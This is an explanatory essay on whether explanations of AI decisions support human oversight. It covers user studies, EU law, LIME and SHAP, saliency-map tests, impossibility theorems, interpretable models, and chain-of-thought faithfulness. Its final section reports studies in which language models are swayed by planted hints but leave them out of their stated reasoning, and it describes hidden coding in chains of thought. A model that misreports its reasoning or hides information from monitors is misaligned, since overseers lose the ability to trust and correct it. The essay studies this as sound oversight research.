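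The mazes were a favourable case for explanation partly because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall is correct however the program found it, like a valid mathematical proof. Loan decisions have no equivalent check. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant's income is low and still miss that the bank's model refused him because of his postcode.

### Reviewing a program's decisions

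A DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University wanted people to be able to say when they would let a program play a strategy game on their behalf, a broader judgement than whether to accept one answer. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the team's series of studies.

In the first study, 124 people tried to predict 14 of a program's decisions in a simple game. Some then saw a map of the parts of the screen that had most influenced the program, some saw bars showing its estimated rewards for each possible action, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both wrote significantly better descriptions of how the program worked than those who saw neither. How accurately people predicted the program's moves varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed evidence of improving with practice.

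The team came to think that people were struggling to work out how to use the explanations as well as what the explanations meant. It therefore gave them a procedure, adapted from the after-action review that the US Army devised in the 1970s. In one version, the reviewer goes through these steps every few rounds:

1. She writes down what she thinks should happen in the next three rounds.
2. She watches the rounds and describes what happened.
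3. She writes why she thinks it happened.
4. She looks at the explanation, a branching diagram of the moves that the program considered and the results it predicted, and writes why she thinks it chose as it did.
5. She writes what she would change about its decisions.

The team then tested the procedure on experienced players of strategy games who had no training in AI. Everyone used the same explanations to look for flaws in the program's reasoning, but only some followed the procedure. Those who followed it reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten flaws the researchers were counting, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

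This is some of the best evidence that people can use explanations to find faults in a system's reasoning. It does not show how much the explanations contributed, because nobody followed the procedure without them. Part of the benefit may come from asking people to commit to a judgment first. The apartment study supports this possibility, since showing people the weights did no harm once they had made their own estimates. But Dodge and colleagues did not test that step separately.

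The procedure is also slow, so it would suit an inspection before a system goes into use, or an inquiry after an accident, much better than a decision that someone has to stop within seconds.

### The most an explanation can be worth

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be bad, its readers may have used it badly, or there may have been nothing left to improve. Guo and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart. They describe a decision by the possible states of the world s, the actions a that someone can take, and a score u(a, s) for taking each action in each state. Someone who knows only how common each state is can average at best

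R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

Someone who also sees the facts x of each case, and uses them perfectly, averages

R₁ = Eₓ[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x]].

The difference R₁ − R₀ is the most that the facts of the case can add to a decision. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation doesn't increase this difference for this perfect reasoner, because a program computes the explanation from the facts and the system's output, both of which she already has. Explanations are useful only because real people can't use all the information in the facts without help.

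People also know something before they see an explanation. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a third score, R₂, the best score anyone could achieve using only the decisions people make without the explanation. The remaining possible gain is R₁ − R₂.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 scans are healthy. A doctor who calls every scan healthy is right 60 times, and perfect use of the scans would give 90. If her own unaided judgements are right 85 times, and nobody could get more out of them, then an explanation can add at most 5 correct answers in 100. If a trial finds that it adds 2, she has gained two-fifths of what was available. (The measured gain can be larger than these limits if people start out making poor use of what they know. If she knows things about her patients that are missing from the data, the ceiling has to include those too.)

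Guo and colleagues applied this to the reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. People were poor at spotting them without help, so their accuracy had a lot of room to improve. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

Highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit of real highlights may not have come from their content. The highlighting may have made people look harder at the text, or made them more willing to follow a program that was much better at the task than they were.

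On the beer and book reviews, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. With one exception, they contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that if the researchers had first collected some decisions made without explanations, the calculation would have predicted this failure before the study.

The method can also be used for questions about the system itself. For what they call an alignment audit, Guo and colleagues trained two text models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. The auditor had to decide whether a model had been trained on the toxic comments. The explanations listed the one to five most important features inside the model, which another program had extracted.

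Three features gave a perfect reasoner about 96 per cent of the possible improvement. The actual auditor, a language model (Qwen3-14B) standing in for people, gained nothing from one feature, 2 percentage points of accuracy from three and 4 points from five. So the explanations contained the evidence, but the auditor made little use of it. The result doesn't show how well human auditors would do, but it does show how researchers can tell whether an explanation lacks useful information or the reader fails to use it.

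Guo and colleagues also write that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve people's understanding. An explanation's value depends on the decision people use it for, so this threatens the safety case less than it seems to. An unfaithful explanation might still help a loan officer predict who will repay, but if she has to find out whether the model uses postcodes, an explanation that hides their use is worse than no explanation.

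### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some explanations compulsory, though this research is still unsettled. The three relevant articles concern "high-risk" systems, which include programs for screening job applicants and assessing people's credit.

Article 13 requires the makers of such a system to design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or override that output, and stop the system. These abilities cover all four steps of oversight.

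Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasised to participants that they could reject the program's suggestions, and people still accepted wrong ones.

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

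The duties in Articles 13 and 14 were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, came into force in July and delayed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much anyone can do with it before the other duties begin.

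An older law that already applies, the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that amounts to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does. *Dimensions of Explainability in AI Alignment* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025), published later that year, still describes the right as not legally binding and cites a paper from 2017.

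In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A company may be able to meet this duty by telling the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result, but not by handing over a complicated formula. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

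The ruling therefore requires the two qualities that this kind of explanation needs, truth and intelligibility. A plausible story that has nothing to do with the decision would not describe what was "actually applied", and a printout of the model's weights would not be "intelligible". The customer still can't easily check whether an intelligible explanation is true, but an authority or court that can inspect the system is better placed to do so.

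### A foundation for oversight?

Krutský and colleagues want explainability to be the foundation of human oversight. They argue that nobody can list every risk in advance, so people have to keep assessing systems and correcting them as new problems appear. Outsiders in particular can't challenge the few companies that build the largest models if they don't know how the models reach their decisions.

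Some researchers propose judging explanation methods by five criteria together: whether lay people can understand the results, whether auditors can, whether the results are faithful to the model, whether people can use them to correct something, and whether the method is practical to run on very large models. They expect these criteria to conflict, since simplifying an explanation for lay people can make it less faithful. They have not yet scored any existing method. The list is a sensible account of what oversight needs from an explanation, but the experiments give little reason to think that current explanations meet these criteria for people judging one case after another.

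Jessica Newman argues in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that explanations have mainly served developers. She cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations, based on about 30 interviews, which found that most used explanations internally. Engineers used them as "sanity checks" and to find misleading patterns in the data. They said it was hard to offer explanations to users because of privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good ones in real time. In another study from that year, 20 designers at IBM said that the available techniques largely failed to meet users' expectations.

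These studies are old for this field, but the pattern they describe fits the experiments. Engineers have time to look for faults, know the system and can change it, so they can complete all four steps. Their work also benefits the public when they fix faults that would have harmed someone. However, the developer decides which faults are worth fixing. A bank's engineers may remove a pattern that loses money and keep one that treats some applicants unfairly.

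Newman doubts that explanation alone creates trust, and cites the English students who protested in the streets in 2020 after learning that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results. The example is convincing about trust, but it also shows oversight working. The students understood the rule, saw that it was unfair to good pupils at weak schools, and helped force the government to withdraw the grades. They could do this because the rule was simple enough to describe in a sentence and there were enough of them to put pressure on the government, whereas a single loan applicant has neither advantage.

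In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He thinks the policies can also do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and by shifting the blame for failures onto the staff who are supposed to catch them.

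The studies by Bansal and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and their colleagues support Green's doubts about people's abilities, but people can do better under some conditions. In the maze study, they accepted fewer wrong answers when mistakes were easy to see, and in the Oregon study, a set procedure helped them find more flaws. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* suggests building such checks into development. A system explains its behaviour, a critic reports whether the explanation passes a test, and the developers use the failures to improve the system. This takes some of the burden off the person who approves individual decisions, but it depends on how well the critic judges the explanations.

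Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and the public could then review the case. Article 14 does not expressly require an experiment to test oversight, but one would not be hard to design. An agency could put known faults into a copy of its system, as a security team might send staff fake phishing emails, and count how many its overseers find with and without explanations. The power to stop the system gives little protection against faults that overseers miss.

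## Explanations computed by a separate method

An overseer can't act on a fault that the explanation leaves out, so the explanation has to be faithful even when nobody can read the model. The usual method is to run a separate program that, without changing the model, varies its inputs and records how its outputs change. These programs mostly produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to a decision. LIME and SHAP are the best known, and both work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

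### LIME: a straight line through nearby cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply among cases that are nearly alike, much as a curve looks straight under a magnifying glass. One of their examples is a program that decides whether a message comes from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. LIME explains its decision on a single message in these steps:

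1. It turns the message into a list of words, each marked as present.
2. It makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the program on each variant and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is higher the closer the variant is to the original message.
5. It fits a linear model, which adds up a number for each word present, to those probabilities. The model may use only a few words, and their numbers are the explanation.

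In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the program, z is a variant of the message x, and z′ is the list of words left in z. L measures how badly g approximates f near x. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as "near". Ω penalises complexity, here by ruling out any g that uses too many words.

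The program was right on 94 per cent of the test messages. But LIME's explanation of one decision gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME will fail. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", an explanation based on patches of the picture can't express that, because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even near x, no linear model will fit it, but LIME can measure and report how well its linear model fits the variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainties. For instance, the variants are random, so another run may give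 somewhat different numbers.

### SHAP: an average over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. SHAP treats the features as the workers and the model's output as the proceeds. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

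φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others take values from a baseline, such as the training data. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

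Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that sum one number per feature, only this formula has three properties. The numbers and the baseline add up to the model's output. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number does not fall. LIME's usual weights violate the first or third property, but Lundberg and Lee derive weights that make LIME's regression produce the Shapley values.

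With 20 features there are more than 500,000 sets S for each feature, so in practice SHAP programs estimate the average from a sample of them. The uniqueness result, often taken as a reason to trust SHAP over other methods, justifies the formula to someone who already wants one number per feature. Those numbers may still not answer that person's question.

### Two loan models with the same explanation

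Suppose a bank considers whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she has a clean credit record. A strict model approves her only if she has both, and a lenient model approves her if she has at least one. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

| What the applicant has | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 0 | 1 |
| Record only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

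An applicant with both the job and the record gets the loan from either model. To explain the decision, SHAP starts from a baseline applicant with neither, adds the two features in each possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Under the strict model, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Under the lenient model, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so its average is 0.5 under both models.

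The applicant is thinking of leaving her job and wants to know whether she would still have got the loan without it. She would have under the lenient model but not under the strict one, yet SHAP produces the same explanation for both. The explanation is correct in both cases, because it divides the credit for the approval fairly, but it doesn't show what would happen if her employment changed.

LIME's scores depend on how it weights the combinations of features. Suppose it uses each of the four combinations once. If all four count equally, LIME also gives each feature 0.5 under both models. If each missing feature divides a combination's weight by four, each feature gets 0.8 under the strict model and 0.2 under the lenient one, which reflects the difference between the models. But someone has to choose how fast the weight falls, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's choice is a rule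 of thumb.

The bank can give the applicant an explanation without either method by running its model again with the job removed and telling her the result. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of answer, which a pair of 0.5s doesn't provide, in its ruling on credit checks.

### Maps that survive the loss of the model

For images, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, which marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A map that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird looks convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all.

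"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that map which pixels matter to a network's output. It replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing it, and nobody could use that map to find a fault in the network. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change however much of the network was random. Two other methods passed the test: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer.

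Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had become random, the pattern of positive and negative values was gone, but the outline of the bird was still visible. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. The Integrated Gradients maps for handwritten digits still showed the digits, and the group thought an analyst might well mistake them for real explanations.

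They compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. The results looked strikingly alike. The object in a photograph usually has the clearest outline, so a map of edges will tend to highlight the object and look plausible, whatever the network was doing.

Later papers narrowed these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tried that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to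 random weights. The 2018 results therefore don't show that saliency maps are unreliable in general. But passing the test shows only that a method's maps change when the network does, and such maps can still misrepresent what the network is doing.

### When the methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against refusal.

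The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. They didn't expect the numbers to match, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures of agreement, the simplest of which is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If two lists of five share three features, their agreement is 0.6. They compared six methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, and found that disagreement was common across all of them.

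They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may answer different questions. This is true of LIME's 0.8 and SHAP's 0.5 for the strict loan model, but few users know which question their method answers. Agreement also proves little, since LIME with equal weights agrees perfectly with SHAP on the loan models, yet neither distinguishes between the models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations disagree less, and lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. That would spare developers some confusion, but it could also remove a useful warning.

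### A limit on what attributions can settle

Someone might hope that a better attribution method would fix all this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot, at least for questions about what happens when a feature changes. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
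- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class. Whatever behaviour the user is testing for near the case, the class contains models that combine it with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

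SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose that a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Her sensitivity is the lowest rate at which she detects the behaviour in any model that has it, and her specificity is the lowest rate at which she correctly clears any model that doesn't. The theorem states that if she relies on the attribution alone,

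sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so she can have no guarantee of doing better than a coin.

A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose a bank's score depends only on income, an applicant scores 0.7, and the average customer scores 0.5. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be 0.2, whether the score is rising, flat or falling at her income. She therefore can't conclude from a positive attribution that earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem occurs with many features. For any attribution and any local behaviour, the class contains a model that has both.

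This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on models produced by ordinary training. The group therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables with named features, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, and few people want to know about a single pixel.

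Attributions can mislead even for very simple models. For models of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a different impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that assign scores to groups of features instead of single features.

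The remedy in *Impossibility Theorems* is the one that worked for the loan applicant, which is to query the model directly. To find out whether a model ignores a feature, the user tries n random values of it within a range δ. She never wrongly accuses a model that ignores the feature, and she catches one that responds to it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Here ε is the smallest change in output that she cares about, and L is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, she catches the model 92 per cent of the time with five queries. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, she needs about 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only if she already has a fairly specific suspicion.

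### What an explanation rules out

To query a model directly, a person must already have a question. Many people want an explanation because they don't know what to ask, and would be glad to learn anything about how the model behaves. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of single decisions tell them anything about its behavior.

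They start from F, the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the user knows about it. Learning the model's output for one case narrows this to F_predict, the functions that give the same output. The explanation narrows it again to F_explain, the functions that would also have received the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict).

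Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit noise. To calculate it, one draws n random cases, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, finds the function in the set that best matches the labels, and averages the quality of the match over many repetitions. If F_explain fits noise as well as F_predict does, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model might behave on other cases.

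The loan models illustrate this on a small scale, although the theorems are about continuous data. Eight yes-or-no rules based on a job and a credit record approve an applicant who has both. If SHAP gives each feature 0.5, only two of the eight remain, the strict rule and the lenient one. With so few possibilities to begin with, the explanation rules out most of them, but it still doesn't separate the two rules the applicant wanted to tell apart. A neural network leaves many more possibilities open.

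Günther and colleagues prove theorems for four kinds of explanation, assuming that the data have a probability density and that the program calculates the explanation exactly.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradients are bounded and change slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
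| A rule that usually gives the same decision | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| A similar case with a different decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth has a known limit, or no closer case gets a different decision |

An explanation can also become informative if the developer guarantees that it is stable, meaning it changes only slowly between a case and its neighbours within a stated distance. For gradients, this guarantee is enough even when the user knows only that the model's gradients are bounded. Without some such guarantee, uninformative explanations of the same kind remain uninformative when combined, however many the user collects.

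For a model made of curves, like the readable one for pneumonia, SHAP recovers exactly what each curve contributed to a particular patient's prediction. But Günther and colleagues prove that this explanation is still uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because it gives only one point on each curve. A doctor who reads the model itself sees the whole curve.

However, "uninformative" is a weaker claim in the theorem than in ordinary English. Suppose a phone company tells a customer it would have accepted her if she had earned €200 more a month. She has learned something true and useful, but the explanation isn't informative in the technical sense because it reveals the model's output for only one more input. The theorems are a bigger problem for an auditor, who wants to use a handful of explanations to draw conclusions about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues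 find it hard to imagine that current methods could be appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

They leave open how simple a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice. Other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so the condition for gradients may not be very restrictive.

All of this holds when the developer is honest. A dishonest developer can build an unacceptable model that looks acceptable when such methods are used to explain it.

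### The case for attribution as a debugging tool

Developers still use these methods, and they can reasonably argue that someone looking for bugs needs only a hint that she can check in some other way. If LIME highlights the word "Posting", she can delete the word from the data, retrain the program and see what happens. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes this view, treating explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model.

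In a well-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its decisions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
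|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students had all taken a machine learning course. They also saw the same pictures twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. The classifier was simple, with one glaring fault. Still, 13 more students noticed the snow, which is a large effect.

In another study, people with no training in machine learning compared the original religion program with a version trained after researchers had removed many of the misleading words from the data. The original scored higher on the standard test, at 94.0 per cent against 88.6 per cent, but lower on web pages from elsewhere, at 57.3 per cent against 69.0 per cent. Most people who saw the explanations picked the cleaned version, while anyone going by the standard test would have picked the wrong one. Other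 people then used the explanations to choose words to delete. After three rounds, each with new people who spent an average of 3.6 minutes on it, the program did much better on the outside pages.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which concern what follows from attributions alone. It does mean the methods are better at raising suspicions than at settling them. An attribution that highlights snow gives the developer something to investigate, but one that highlights the animal doesn't show that the classifier ignores snow, because many models that use snow could have received the same attribution. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model relies on, it found over 90 per cent of them. But they tested it on small, readable models that relied on at most ten words per decision, because they knew which words those models used.

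### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining unreadable models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people in fields like healthcare and criminal justice should use models that are readable from the start. People can read such a model directly, so they don't need a separate explanation that might misrepresent how it makes decisions.

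The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee, for example, justify SHAP partly by saying that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) replies that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an unreadable model, and that most people who use one haven't tried to build a readable alternative. The readable pneumonia model supports this view, since it kept most of the accuracy that neural networks had gained.

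The religion program suggests another reason to be cautious about estimates of how much accuracy people lose by choosing a readable model. Removing words whose use nobody could justify lowered the program's score on the standard test by 5.4 points but raised its score on outside pages by 11.7. If part of an unreadable model's lead comes from similar patterns, the test exaggerates what people would lose by giving that model up. One example can't show how often this happens, and a readable model can learn such patterns too, although people are more likely to notice them there.

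Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Some image models are meant to be readable in larger pieces. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one designed to show how much each patch of the picture matters. The researchers applied the test with random weights to it, and its maps changed a great deal, as they should. This is encouraging, but a reader learns less from such a map than a doctor learns from a graph of risk against age, because the map shows only where the model found its evidence and the reader still has to guess what that evidence was.

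Nobody has a readable substitute for large language models. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that Rudin was writing when people could still choose between a readable model and an unreadable one, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". His proposed design, the Glassbox Framework, keeps the language model but does not let it make the decision.

The decision would fall to a Bayesian network, a diagram of named variables in which arrows show what depends on what and tables give the probabilities. Leonelli works through an invented application for a state benefit:

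1. Experts and officials draw the network in advance. It has four conditions (employment, income, residency and past contributions) that lead to eligibility.
2. The language model reads the applicant's file and proposes a value for each condition. It is confident that she is unemployed but also finds signs of a regular income.
3. The network detects that these two findings fit badly together, and sends the language model back to look at the evidence on income, such as bank statements and contracts.
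4. The language model now reports that she receives no income, and the network calculates a probability of 0.87 that she is eligible.
5. The system keeps a record of each condition, its evidence and its probability, so the applicant can dispute a particular one.

The network treats the language model's findings as evidence that shifts a probability, not as facts. Suppose the network puts the chance of a regular income at 20 per cent, and the language model's finding is nine times as likely if there is a regular income as if there isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, or about 69 per cent. A confident misreading by the language model would therefore do less damage than if the network took the finding as certain.

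The proposal is a sketch, and Leonelli lists several unsolved problems. A language model's confidence is a score for words, and there is no agreed way to convert it into the probabilities the network needs. The same phrase in a file may bear on different conditions depending on its context. If the language model consistently misses a certain kind of evidence, the network can reach the wrong answer, and nothing in its structure would reveal the error. Experts may also disagree about how to draw the network. A badly drawn one would produce tidy records of wrong decisions, which officials might trust more than an answer with no explanation.

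The record would be faithful to the network's calculation but wouldn't explain why the language model read the file as it did, a step that people can't inspect. The CoBots' narrations had a similar gap, because they were faithful to the route plan whether or not the robot had followed it. The design suits decisions like benefit claims, where the law already lists the conditions. When a language model writes software or answers open-ended questions, the network can't be built because nobody can list the relevant variables in advance.

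## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply, without running an attribution method or drawing a network of variables. People often explain themselves this way too, and psychologists have known for half a century that such explanations can be sincere and still wrong.

### Stockings and photographs

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

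Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people explain their choices by working out which reasons would make sense, much as an onlooker would. In other experiments, they compared people's accounts of what had influenced them with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation. The accounts and guesses agreed closely, even where both were wrong. If people explain their own choices no better than strangers do, they probably have no special access to how they chose.

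Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. Their 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had preferred it. People caught only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for the choice, some of which cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

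Nothing in the wording of these explanations shows that they are unfaithful. The researchers could tell only because they had set up the real cause themselves, and most tests of language models' explanations use the same method.

### Before and after the answer

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to lend to an applicant. The model answers "no", and the bank asks why. The model writes this self-explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to the refusal. The model's earlier internal calculations are still available while it writes, so it could report them faithfully, but it could also write whatever usually follows such a question.

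A language model writes its chain of thought before the answer and reads it while producing the answer. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces each one in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back in a later pass. Asked for 17 × 24 + 389, it might write "17 × 24 = 408" and then add 389 to the 408 to get 797. If the written text is part of the computation in this way, changing the 408 to 508 should change the answer too.

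That makes a chain of thought more promising than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen, each of which calls for a different test.

| Failure | What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer first and writes reasoning to fit | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
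| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra passes, but the words don't reflect what it calculates in them | Alter or cut the text, and check whether the answer changes as it should |
| Hidden coding | The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Paraphrase the text, and check whether the model does worse |

### Planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention planted cues that influence their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in one version they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was A. The models then chose A more often, and cues like this lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In their chains of thought, the models justified the wrong answers on other grounds.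 Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found only one that mentioned the bias.

Those models wrote a chain of thought only when the prompt asked for one. Later "reasoning models" learned to write long chains of thought through training that rewarded correct answers, so they might rely more on what they write. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer left in the file's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

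That is much better than one in 426, though the two studies used different cues and aren't directly comparable. A reader who relied on the chain of thought would still have missed the hint's influence more than half the time.

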